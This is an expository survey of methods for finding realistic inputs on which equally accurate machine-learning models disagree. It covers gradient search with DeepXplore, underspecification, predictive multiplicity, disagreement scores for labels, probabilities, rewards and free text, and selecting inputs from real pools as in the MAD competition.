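# Finding realistic inputs on which models trained for the same task disagree, by methods other than gradient search

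## What the task is, and why gradient search gives unrealistic inputs

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by its accuracy on a test set, a sample of examples similar to the training data but kept out of training. Two models can reach the same accuracy on the test set and still give different answers elsewhere. People who test models therefore look for disagreement inputs, on which the two or more models under test give different outputs. The idea comes from differential testing in software engineering, which means running several programs with the same purpose, such as two C compilers, on the same input and investigating every difference. With learned models, it is often easy to find some disagreement input but much harder to find a realistic one, which could plausibly turn up when people use the models. A developer choosing between two models needs the realistic ones.

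### The red square

Suppose a shape classifier is trained only on pictures of red circles and blue squares. One model could learn to classify them by shape and another by colour, and both would get every training picture right. If the test pictures come from the same source, both models will score 100% on those too. But they disagree on a red square, which the first model classifies as a square and the second as a circle. A blue circle would also separate them, but more red circles or blue squares would not.

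Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) set up the same situation with handwritten digits in *Agree to Disagree*. They gave each digit its own colour in the training set, so that every 1 was pink and every 5 was orange. An ordinarily trained network then scored 12.3% on digits of random colour, close to the 10% expected from guessing, because it had learned colour and almost nothing about shape.

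*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Which model it returns can depend on seemingly unimportant choices, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. Underspecification differs from the problem of misleading training data, which can push every model towards the same bad rule and so give them all the same defects. In an underspecified procedure the defects vary from model to model, so comparing the models can expose them.

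D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, varying only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points, so the copies were interchangeable by this measure. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose more than twentyfold, to 2.4 points. Pairs of copies gave different answers on 16.0% of ImageNet pictures and 50.9% of pictures in ObjectNet, a set of crowdsourced photographs that show familiar kinds of object in varied settings and positions. Part of this gap comes from the choice of objects, since pairs disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes. The copies classified only about 26% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly, so in many of these disagreements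 both answers were probably wrong.

ObjectNet matters here because its pictures are real photographs, and half of them were disagreement inputs. A medical example from the same study is closer to actual use. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again differing only in random initialisation, and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these photographs than on the standard test set. Two versions had nearly identical calibration (the match between predicted probability and actual frequency of disease) on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic would run into this just by buying a new type of camera.

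Those results date from 2020, and larger models may have less of the problem. In the same study, copies of a much larger classifier, pre-trained on far more images, disagreed on 25.3% of ObjectNet pictures. That is half the rate of ResNet-50, but still well above the larger classifier's 9.4% on comparable ImageNet pictures. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models that differed in seed. The predictions converged early in training, diverged sharply, and then slowly converged again, except in the smaller models, which never reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster. Agreement on rare words and content words lagged behind agreement on frequent words and function words. This suggests that differences due to seed alone will be harder to find by chance in large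 models, and that ordinary text full of common words is a poor place to look.

### What a disagreement proves

If a question has one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one model is wrong. A tester can notice this without knowing the right answer, which is a large practical advantage because labels cost money and sometimes need an expert. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) points out that even a security professional has trouble telling whether a program file is malicious without running it. A tester who looks for disagreement can run the models on any number of unlabelled inputs and bring in a judge, the person or model that decides which output is right, only for the inputs on which the models disagree.

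The alternative is to start from a labelled input, change it slightly, and count a changed output as an error. This is how researchers make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. The method assumes that the true label stays the same, which is safe for tiny changes but doubtful for large ones. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, argue that disagreement removes the need for this assumption, because two models that disagree cannot both be right, whatever the altered image now shows.

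The argument fails when the question has no single answer, as with a scrawl that people read equally easily as a 3 or a 7. It also gives no signal when all the models under test make the same mistake. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it minor, because most networks are designed and trained independently and are unlikely to share errors. The coloured digits are evidence against this. Pagliardini and colleagues averaged their 12.3% over five training runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so every run must have ended near chance. Two models from those runs would both classify a pink 5 as a 1, and comparing them would reveal no error. Pagliardini and colleagues attribute this to ordinary training's bias towards the simplest feature that works, so they train a second model to disagree with the first.

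### Gradient search

The obvious way to find inputs on which models disagree is to increase a disagreement score, which measures how far apart the models' outputs are on an input. Gradient search does this by using calculus to find how quickly the score would rise or fall with a small change to each number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. The list of these rates is the gradient. The search changes the input slightly in the direction of the gradient, recalculates, and repeats. Training uses the same calculus but changes the model's weights instead of the input. Gradient search needs access to the weights, so a model that testers can only query requires a black-box method, which uses only the model's outputs.

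DeepXplore, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, is the best-known example. It starts from a seed input (no relation to the random seed), an existing unlabelled example to which all the models under test assign the same class $c$. It picks one model $j$ at random and then changes the input $x$ to increase

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that model $k$ gives to class $c$. The first term keeps the other models at their original answer, and the second drives model $j$ away from it. The third raises the output of a neuron $n$ that no test input has yet activated. Pei and colleagues added it so that the search would exercise different parts of the networks instead of repeatedly finding the same fault. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the terms. The search stops when model $j$ gives a different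 class from the rest.

Pei and colleagues restricted the changes DeepXplore could make, because an unrestricted search would produce unrealistic inputs. On images, it could make the whole picture uniformly lighter or darker, cover one small rectangle, or add many tiny black rectangles to imitate dirt on a lens. On Android apps, it could add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components, but not delete any, so that the app would still run. They tested fifteen networks, three on each of five datasets, with 2,000 seed inputs at a time. DeepXplore found between 1,969 and 1,996 disagreement inputs for each ImageNet classifier and between 789 and 1,253 for each PDF malware detector. Finding one took less than a second on average on a laptop. In the paper's first example, a self-driving model correctly steers left on a road picture but steers right, into the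 guardrail, when the same picture is slightly darker.

The search also worked on models that were nearly the same. For two small digit classifiers whose training sets differed by 100 examples out of 60,000, it took about 616 steps to find an input on which they disagreed. When the training sets differed by 10,000 examples, it took 257 steps. When they differed by a single example, it found no such input within the limit of 1,000 steps.

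Golan and colleagues wanted to know which of several networks classifies images most like people do, so they needed images on which the networks make different predictions. Their score for two models and two classes, say 3 and 7, is high only if one model is confident of a 7 and not a 3 while the other is confident of a 3 and not a 7. They started from random noise and followed the gradient of this score for every pair among nine digit classifiers and, in a second experiment, among seven classifiers of small colour photographs. When both networks in a pair had only learned to map images to labels, the resulting pictures usually meant nothing to a human viewer, though the networks confidently gave them different labels. Adding non-digit images to one network's training did not fix this.

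When one of the two models had also learned what digits look like, and classified images by how well it could account for them, the search almost always produced a recognisable digit, and people read it as that model did. Thirty people rated 820 digit images, and a model of this type predicted their ratings best overall. On ordinary test digits alone, however, the networks trained only on labels predicted people's ratings better, and no model came as close to the average person's ratings as other people did.

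### Why the results are not realistic

Gradient search gives unrealistic inputs because an input can change in so many directions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel has about 150,000 numbers. Suppose, for a rough calculation, that the gap between two models' scores depends on each of these numbers with a weight of 0.01. Changing one number by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, moves the gap by 0.0001. Changing all 150,000 by that amount, each in the direction that widens the gap, moves it by 15. That is enough to change almost any classification, yet a person would see no difference in the picture. Real networks are more complicated, but small changes add up in much the same way.

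Pagliardini and colleagues ran into this problem when they considered searching for disagreement inputs near their training examples. The search worked on a toy problem with two input numbers. They rejected it for complex, high-dimensional inputs and deep networks, because a small bounded perturbation that maximises the disagreement would be easy to find most of the time. If nearly every image has such a perturbation, finding one tells us little about the two models in particular. Two networks that both learned shape will still have slightly different leftover weights on individual pixels, and gradient search exploits those differences. If the search starts from a red circle and compares the shape model with the colour model, it will probably return a red circle with faint speckle. The red square would show what each model had learned, but its pixel values are much further from those of the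 starting image.

Restricting the changes does not reliably keep inputs valid. A valid input belongs to the task, and competent people can give it one label. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked the output of DeepXplore and two other tools and judged 42% of the generated tests invalid on average. For DeepXplore on handwritten digits, covering a rectangle produced over 90% invalid images, while the many tiny rectangles produced under 1%. The lighting change produced 94% invalid images for one network and under 1% for two others. The study's automatic check measured resemblance to the training data, so it may have rejected readable digits on unusually grey backgrounds. The share of invalid inputs also depends on the tools and the check. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce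 Invalid Inputs*, found 84% of generated inputs valid by automated validators, though some of these had lost their expected label.

The method also cannot produce many realistic changes. A later version of *DeepXplore* in *Communications of the ACM* says that the gradient is difficult to compute directly for snow or rain on a road, and that simulating the shadows of other objects was still an open problem. The search therefore covers changes whose gradients are easy to compute, which are not necessarily the ones a car will meet.

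Golan and colleagues chose unrealistic images on purpose, because a network with enough parameters can match human labels on natural images while using the wrong features, and only unfamiliar images severely test whether its features are right. This seems right to me for comparing theories of human vision, which doesn't require plausible images. But a disagreement over noise doesn't tell a developer how two models will differ in use.

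### Generative models, and what each method gives up

One way to stay near plausible inputs is to search a space other than raw pixels. A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. Many work from a latent space, a space of short lists of numbers, each of which the model can turn into a full input. In a variational autoencoder, a common type, an encoder network maps an image to a region of this space and a decoder network maps a point in the space back to an image. A random change to a digit's pixels gives speckle, whereas a small move in the latent space tends to give another digit, perhaps thicker or more slanted. Dola and colleagues added such a model to DeepXplore's objective as a measure of plausibility and obtained 5.6 times as many valid digit images, but they used the same model to guide the search and to judge validity.

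Every method for producing disagreement inputs has to balance realism, the number of disagreement inputs it finds for a given effort, and novelty, meaning how far those inputs differ from existing data and from one another. In three trials of Pei and colleagues' own tool on digits, the term for unused neurons moved the images further from their seeds but reduced the number of disagreement inputs by 10 to 14%. They warn that this number alone is a poor measure for images, since tiny changes to one disagreement input yield many more with the same cause. Realism and novelty conflict too. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026) write in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* that current latent-space methods may return near-copies of their seeds, which reveal few faults, or search so far from the data that the images lose their meaning.

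The red square is an example of that conflict. A generative model trained only on red circles and blue squares may never produce one, and a check for resemblance to the training data may reject it, even though red squares are ordinary objects. Realism therefore has to mean likeness to the inputs the models will receive in use, and a tester needs information about those inputs beyond the models' training data.

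## Choosing the models and scoring how far they disagree

Before searching for inputs on which models disagree, a tester has to choose which models to compare and how to score their disagreement. If the models are badly matched, most disagreements only confirm that one is worse. A badly chosen score may rank inputs highest even though the models hardly differ on them in any way that matters.

### Why near-equal accuracy matters

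Disagreements are more informative when the two models are equally accurate. If one model gets 95% of a test set right and another gets 60%, the weaker model will be the wrong one on most inputs where they differ, which the tester already knew from the accuracy figures. The gap in accuracy between models A and B is the share of inputs that only A gets right minus the share that only B gets right. If the gap is zero, those shares are equal, so the disagreements contain as many failures of A as of B, and the tester could not have found any of them from the accuracy figures.

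In *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026) compared a 27-billion-weight decision model, which picks one answer from a fixed list, with a copy that stores most of its weights in about four bits each. On 31,275 questions, the copy got only six fewer right. But 436 answers had changed from right to wrong, so 430 had changed from wrong to right.

Both models should also be accurate. If each is wrong on a share $e$ of inputs, they can disagree on anywhere from none of the inputs, when their errors are identical, to $2e$ of them, when their errors never fall on the same input. Poor models disagree often, but in many of those cases both answers are wrong. *DiffGAN* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), a method for testing pairs of image classifiers, therefore assumes that the two models have similar and high accuracy. Its main intended use is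 choosing between models that different teams built for the same task.

How close two models' accuracies must be to count as near-equal depends on the size of the test set. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of several medical image classifiers, changing only the random starting weights of the last layer. On breast ultrasound images, one classifier's copies varied in accuracy by up to 16%, but a statistical test that accounted for the number of images could not distinguish them from the best copy.

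### How often near-equal models disagree

Renard, Laugel and Detyniecki (2021), in *Understanding Prediction Discrepancies in Machine Learning Classifiers*, measured disagreement on tables of numerical data about subjects such as house prices and lost customers. They used a standard tool to train many classifiers on each dataset and kept the best ones, whose performance differed by less than 5%. These classifiers disagreed on 10.64% to 28.81% of the validation cases, depending on the dataset. The study counted a case as a disagreement if even one classifier differed from the rest, so a single pair would usually disagree less often.

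The usual name for this is predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, define it as the ability of a prediction problem to admit several models that perform almost equally well but give conflicting predictions. Papers also write "Rashomon effect" and, in industry, "churn". Marx and colleagues take the best model $h_0$ and the set $S_\epsilon$ of all models whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher, and define two measures over $n$ cases:

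$$\text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbb{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the developer switched to one competing model. Ambiguity is the share of cases for which at least one competing model gives a different prediction from the developer's model. In an example from the paper, four classifiers each get a different quarter of 100 cases wrong. Any two of them differ on 50 cases, so the discrepancy is 50%. The ambiguity is 100% because, for every case, switching to at least one of the other models would change the prediction.

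On data about reoffending in the United States, Marx and colleagues found a model that was only 1% less accurate than the best one but gave conflicting predictions for over 17% of people. The choice of model affected the prediction for 44%. These figures are worst cases, because the method searches all simple linear models for the ones that conflict most. A developer who trains a few models may see much less conflict, and *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that disagreement among similarly accurate models may be far less severe than such analysis suggests. The 50 medical copies are closer to what a developer would see, and the share of images on which they were not unanimous ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound.

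### What the models should differ in

The easiest way to get a second model is to train the first one again with a new random seed. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two image classifiers that differ only in their seed disagree about as often as each of them makes a mistake, or slightly less. They prove that the two rates are equal on average if the runs are calibrated as a group. This means, for example, that among images that 70% of runs label "cat", 70% are cats, and likewise for every other label and percentage. The true label then behaves like the answer of one more run, so a run differs from the truth as often as it differs from another run. Two runs with 5% error should therefore disagree on roughly 5% of ordinary inputs.

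Models that differ in more than the seed disagree more. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, compared a ResNet-50 with other ImageNet classifiers, most with 74% to 78% accuracy. They counted the images that exactly one model of each pair got right. The count was lowest when only the seed differed, and it was progressively higher for differences in training settings, architecture, training objective and training data. Differences in training data also produced a pattern that a person could describe. A version of CLIP, trained on captioned web images, did better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed in architecture did not specialize in particular classes.

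The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, may matter too. The theoretical analysis in *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) indicates that plain gradient descent learns features one at a time, strongest first, while the newer optimizer Muon learns them all at the same rate. If this carries over to large networks, a model trained with Muon might learn shape from the coloured digits while one trained with gradient descent learns only colour, which would make them a useful pair to compare.

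Language models with more similar origins also share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two models that differed only in the seed of their final training, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar errors when they come from the same provider or have the same architecture. It also reports that more accurate models make more similar errors, even when they come from different providers, so disagreements may be hardest to find between the strongest models.

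Comparing a model with its updated version is a special case, because the new version is usually better overall and the tester wants to know what it does worse. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts negative flips, which are inputs that the old model gets right and the new one gets wrong. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 gave the expected answer, the blue whale, but its successor Qwen3 answered "howler monkey". The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the number of inputs the old model gets right.

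### Scores for labels and probabilities

The simplest disagreement score for two classifiers $f_A$ and $f_B$ is label mismatch:

$$d(x) = \mathbb{1}[f_A(x) \neq f_B(x)].$$

A score that records only whether two models disagree needs just their final answers. With more than two models, a tester can average it over all pairs. The score treats all disagreements alike, so it cannot rank them, and it does not change as a search gets closer to a disagreement.

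If the labels form a hierarchy, the score can reflect how different they are. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, a method for selecting photographs, point out that it is worse to mistake a chihuahua for a watermelon than for another breed of dog. They place each label in WordNet, a database that arranges concepts from general to specific, and add up the weights $w(e)$ of the links $e$ on the shortest path $\mathcal{P}$ between the two labels:

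$$d_w(x) = \sum_{e \in \mathcal{P}} w(e), \qquad w(e) \propto 2^{-l}.$$

Here $l$ is the depth of the more general end of the link, so links near the top of the hierarchy count most. The distance from "drake" to "American coot", two water birds, is 0.0037. The distance from "fountain" to "church" is 0.0859, about 23 times as large.

Many classifiers also give a probability for each class, and the score can then be the distance between the two lists of probabilities. Aghababaeyan and colleagues use the Euclidean distance, which they chose because it is cheap to compute, and add 1 if the labels differ:

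$$D(x) = \sqrt{\sum_{i} \big(p_A(i) - p_B(i)\big)^2} \;+\; \mathbb{1}[f_A(x) \neq f_B(x)].$$

The added 1 changes the ranking of these two images:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Distance | Same label? | Distance plus 1 if labels differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85) | (0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.55) | 0.35 | yes | 0.35 |
| Image B | (0.45, 0.40, 0.10, 0.05) | (0.35, 0.50, 0.10, 0.05) | 0.14 | no | 1.14 |

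For image A the distance is $\sqrt{3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.3^2} = \sqrt{0.12} \approx 0.35$, and both models predict the fourth class. For image B it is $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.14$, but model 1 predicts the first class and model 2 the second. Distance alone ranks A first, although the models agree on it. Adding 1 when the predicted classes differ puts B first. It always ranks an image the models disagree on above one they agree on, because two lists of probabilities with the same top class are always less than 1 apart. Their distance comes close to 1 only if one model puts nearly all its probability on one class and the other spreads its probability almost evenly over many classes, with the same class just ahead.

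Other distances between probabilities are common. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_A(i) - p_B(i)|$, which gives 0.3 for image A and 0.1 for image B. Averaged over a whole dataset, it is a good guide to how many labels will change. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), the share of changed answers was between 0.89 and 1.29 times this distance for the central 95% of 802 compressed set-ups. On a single input it can still mislead, as image A shows. Sheng and Lu use the Kullback–Leibler divergence and its symmetric form, the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

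$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p(i) \log \frac{p(i)}{q(i)}, \qquad \mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \quad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q).$$

The new model's confidence was the best predictor of negative flips on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics. Measures of change between versions helped most often on harder mathematics and code. These results only partly supported the expectation that negative flips would be more likely on questions where the update had changed the output more.

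People sometimes use the predicted probability itself, as in medicine and lending, so models that agree on the label can still disagree in a way that matters. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) show two models of almost equal quality that make the same yes-or-no prediction on every input, although one puts a certain person's risk at 9.3% and the other at 40%. They count two risk estimates as conflicting if $|p_A(x) - p_B(x)| \geq \delta$ and let the user choose the threshold $\delta$, since a gap that matters in a hospital may not matter elsewhere.

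### Scores for rewards and free text

A reward model gives a number to a written response according to how much people are likely to prefer it, and developers use such models to train language models. Two reward models may use quite different scales. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, therefore rescale each model's scores $s$ to run from 0 to 1 over the whole dataset and compare the models' margins between two responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ to the same prompt $q$:

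$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}, \qquad D = \Big| \big[s'_A(q,a_1) - s'_A(q,a_2)\big] - \big[s'_B(q,a_1) - s'_B(q,a_2)\big] \Big|.$$

If model A gives the responses 0.9 and 0.3 and model B gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the margins are 0.6 and −0.2, and the disagreement score is 0.8. Like plain distance between probabilities, this score can be high even when the models agree on the answer. If A gives 0.9 and 0.1 and B gives 0.5 and 0.45, the disagreement score is still 0.75, although both models score the first response higher. The rescaling also depends on the two most extreme scores in the dataset, so one outlier can shrink all of a model's other margins towards zero.

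Free text has no fixed list of answers to compare. If the tester can read the models' token probabilities, one option is to check how likely each model finds the same text. Sheng and Lu take the old model's answer $y_{\text{old}}$ and compute

$$\Delta = \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{old}}) - \mathrm{NLL}_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{old}}),$$

where NLL is the average negative log-probability per token. A positive value means that the new model gives the old answer a lower probability than the old model did.

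Without token probabilities, a judge can grade the answers. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for prompts that make a model choose between two values, such as following instructions and giving sound business advice. For each prompt, a language model wrote a rubric for each value that ran from 0, for answers that strongly oppose the value, to 6, for answers that strongly favour it. It then graded the answers of twelve models. With $r_i^v$ as the grade of model $i$ on value $v$, the disagreement score for a set of models $M$ is the larger of two standard deviations:

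$$D(x, M) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{STD}\big(\{r_i^v\}_{i \in M}\big).$$

Zhang and colleagues kept the prompts that scored at least 1.5, which guarantees that some pair of models differs by 3 points or more. If the highest and lowest grades differ by $R$, every grade lies within $R/2$ of their midpoint, so the average squared distance from the midpoint is at most $R^2/4$. The variance can't exceed this, because the average squared distance is smallest when measured from the mean. The standard deviation is therefore at most $R/2$, so a standard deviation of 1.5 requires $R \geq 3$. Six grades of 1 and six of 4 meet the threshold exactly.

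A large gap between two models does not guarantee a high standard deviation. If eleven models get a 3 and one gets a 6, the standard deviation is only 0.83. When eleven of twelve models agree, it reaches 1.5 only if they are at one end of the scale and the twelfth is at the other, because a gap of 5 points gives 1.38. A tester who wants to catch one odd model should use the range $R$ instead.

### Disagreement between unsure models

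The two models disagree on Image B, but neither gives its answer a probability above 0.50, and a shift of a few percentage points would make them agree. Inputs like this lie near a decision boundary, where the top two classes are almost tied and small differences between models are enough to change the label. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) compared models with copies converted to run on small devices. When a copy kept its accuracy, most of the changed labels were on inputs where the top two classes had been close. Copies that changed a large share of the labels also changed confident ones.

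Wang and colleagues keep a photograph only if both classifiers give their chosen labels a probability of at least 0.8, which would exclude image B. The score that Golan and colleagues used for digits includes a similar requirement. But a probability of 0.8 may be less reliable from one network than from another, so a tester should calibrate the probabilities before applying one threshold to both. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues had to calibrate their models to get the best results from combining them.

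Such a filter is useful for finding what the models have learned differently. It is less suitable for someone about to replace one model with another, because a customer whose request goes to the wrong department is no better off if the model was unsure. Blagojevich and Sunderland therefore count every changed answer.

### Models that disagree with themselves

Language models usually choose each token at random according to its probability, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. If a model answers yes to a yes-or-no question 95% of the time, two copies of it will disagree 9.5% of the time ($2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05$). If a tester compares them on 100,000 such questions, about 9,500 will look like disagreement inputs, although the models are identical.

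The remedy is a same-model baseline. The tester samples each model twice, measures how often it disagrees with itself, and subtracts the average of the two self-disagreement rates from the rate between the models. If $p_A(i)$ and $p_B(i)$ are the probabilities that the models give answer $i$, and every sample is independent, the result is

$$\Big(1 - \sum_i p_A(i)\,p_B(i)\Big) - \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_i p_A(i)^2\Big) - \frac{1}{2}\Big(1 - \sum_i p_B(i)^2\Big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \big(p_A(i) - p_B(i)\big)^2.$$

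This is half the squared Euclidean distance in the previous formula, and it is zero for identical models. A tester can therefore estimate that distance by repeatedly sampling a model that returns only text.

The baseline disagreement between repeated runs of the same model can be large. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared models' answers through an API with their answers in a chat window. In one comparison, the two differed on 13% of prompts, only about 3.5 percentage points more than repeated runs through the same route. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 0.272 for excess agreement with a second call of itself. Two Gemini models scored 0.289 with each other, about the same as two calls of GPT-5.4.

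One extra sample is too few to judge a single prompt. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) borrows a test from clinical psychology, where a patient's score must change by more than measurement error to count as a real change. Each model answers the prompt several times, and the tester divides the difference between their shares of correct answers by its standard error. A result beyond 1.96 in either direction counts as a reliable change at the 5% level. Across thousands of prompts, the test will still flag about one in twenty by chance.

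Some decisions still change when random sampling is turned off. Blagojevich and Sunderland ran the same 2,400 decisions on models that always return their top option. Restarting a server with identical settings changed up to 22 decisions, and moving the uncompressed model to different serving software changed 6 to 16. Storing the weights in 8 bits changed 21 to 51, and storing them in 4 bits changed 84 to 139. On the smaller of their two models, restarting a 4-bit copy changed 20 decisions, almost as many as the 21 changed by the mildest compression.

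## Selecting real inputs from a large pool

The simplest way to get realistic disagreement inputs is to pick them out of data that already exist. The tester gathers a pool, a large collection of unlabelled real inputs such as web photographs or logged customer requests, and runs all the models under test on every input in it. For each pair of models, the tester ranks the inputs by disagreement score and keeps the top $k$. Only these go to the judge. With $m$ models there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, so the number of inputs to label is at most

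$$\frac{m(m-1)}{2}\,k.$$

This formula does not depend on the size of the pool, so comparing two models with $k = 30$ takes 30 labels whether the pool holds ten thousand inputs or ten million. A larger pool takes more computing, but the top 30 will usually be stronger disagreements because there are more candidates to rank.

### The random-draw baseline

The baseline for any selection method is to draw real inputs at random, run both models and keep the inputs on which they differ. Aghababaeyan and colleagues report that two classifiers of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, disagreed on 82 of the 10,000 test images, with accuracies of 99.26% and 99.50%. Random sampling would therefore find one disagreement in about every 122 images on average. Three other pairs of digit classifiers disagreed on 95, 112 and 268 images. Four pairs trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs,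 disagreed on 618 to 1,993 of 10,000 images, or about one in every 5 to 16.

The first pair of digit classifiers disagreed on 82 of 10,000 images, and at most 29 of these are images that the stronger classifier misread and the weaker one read correctly. This limit follows from their error counts. The weaker classifier misread 74 images and the stronger one 50, for a total of 124 errors. An image that both misread in the same way adds two errors and no disagreement. If they never misread an image in different ways, they made the same mistake on $(124 - 82)/2 = 21$ images, only the weaker classifier failed on 53, and only the stronger one failed on 29. Any images that they misread in different ways would lower all three counts.

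Language models disagree far more often on hard questions. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Pairs of models that both scored above 60% disagreed on 16% to 38% of the questions. More accurate models have less room to disagree, but at these rates a tester can find hundreds of disagreements by running a few thousand questions. The reason to scan a larger pool is to find the strongest disagreements, so that each label is as informative as possible.

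### The MAD competition

Wang and colleagues called their method MAD, for maximum discrepancy, and ran it as a competition among eleven ImageNet classifiers. They doubted that accuracies on ImageNet's test images would carry over to other photographs, because researchers had tuned classifiers against those same images for years. They collected 168,000 pictures from Flickr, covering 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. To keep the pool separate from ImageNet, they took only pictures uploaded after 2013.

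For each pair of classifiers, Wang and colleagues ranked the images by the WordNet distance between the two predicted labels and selected $k = 30$. They required both classifiers to give their predicted labels a probability of at least 0.8, which also removed many Flickr pictures that show none of the 1,000 classes and that a classifier therefore has to mislabel. They kept at most three images with the same predicted label so that one common confusion could not fill all 30 places. The 11 classifiers make 55 pairs, so there were 1,650 images to label, about 1% of the pool.

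Five graduate students in computer vision labelled the images. Picking the right class out of 1,000 is hard for a person, so for each image they answered yes or no to whether it contained the class each of the two classifiers had predicted. The majority vote settled each answer. If more than three students found an image hard to label, the next image in the ranking replaced it.

| Students' finding | Share of images | Use to the tester |
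|---|---|---|
| One classifier right | 53.5% | A failure of the other classifier, and evidence about which is better |
| Both right | 32.9% | No failure; the picture shows two objects, such as guacamole and a mortar |
| Neither right | 13.6% | A failure of each classifier, but little evidence about which is better |

A third of the labels exposed no mistake, because a photograph with several objects has several right answers. Wang and colleagues suggest limiting the pool to pictures with a single prominent object. That would save labels but make the pool less like the pictures people take.

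To turn the labels into a ranking, they computed $a_{ij}$, the share of the 30 images for classifiers $i$ and $j$ that $i$ got right. Each classifier's score $r_i$ then satisfies

$$r_i \;\propto\; \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{a_{ji}}\, r_j .$$

If classifier 1 is right on 24 of the 30 images and classifier 2 on 12, classifier 1's ratio is 2 and classifier 2's is 0.5. The factor $r_j$ makes beating a strong opponent count for more than beating a weak one.

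The resulting ranking mostly matched the ImageNet ranking. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.89 between the two, where 1 means the same order, though the ranks they print give 0.87. The best two classifiers swapped places and ResNet34 stayed last. PNASNet-5-Large moved the most, falling from third to seventh. SENet154 rose from fifth to third and SE-ResNet-101 from seventh to fifth. VGG16BN, an older design, overtook ResNet101, although its ImageNet accuracy was four percentage points lower.

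Wang and colleagues interpret these changes in rank as evidence about network design. For example, both classifiers that rose two places use a component called squeeze-and-excitation. The evidence is weak, since the paper compares each pair on only 30 images and gives no margin of error for the ranks. The rankings were stable for any $k$ above 15, but they were compared with the ranking for $k = 30$, which includes the same images.

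The images may be more useful than the ranking. ImageNet's manhole covers are mostly centred on a clean background, whereas those from the competition were partly hidden, oddly coloured, badly lit or photographed from unusual angles. Some failures had identifiable causes. Classifiers associated snorkels with underwater scenes, basketballs with courts and toasters with toasted bread, and some confidently predicted an object based on its usual surroundings. One of the top two classifiers tended to label the object in the foreground, while the other tended to label the background.

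The competition misses mistakes that the classifiers share, and there can be many of them. VGG16BN and ResNet34 gave the same wrong answer on 3,149 of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, a set that other researchers had built from images that fool classifiers.

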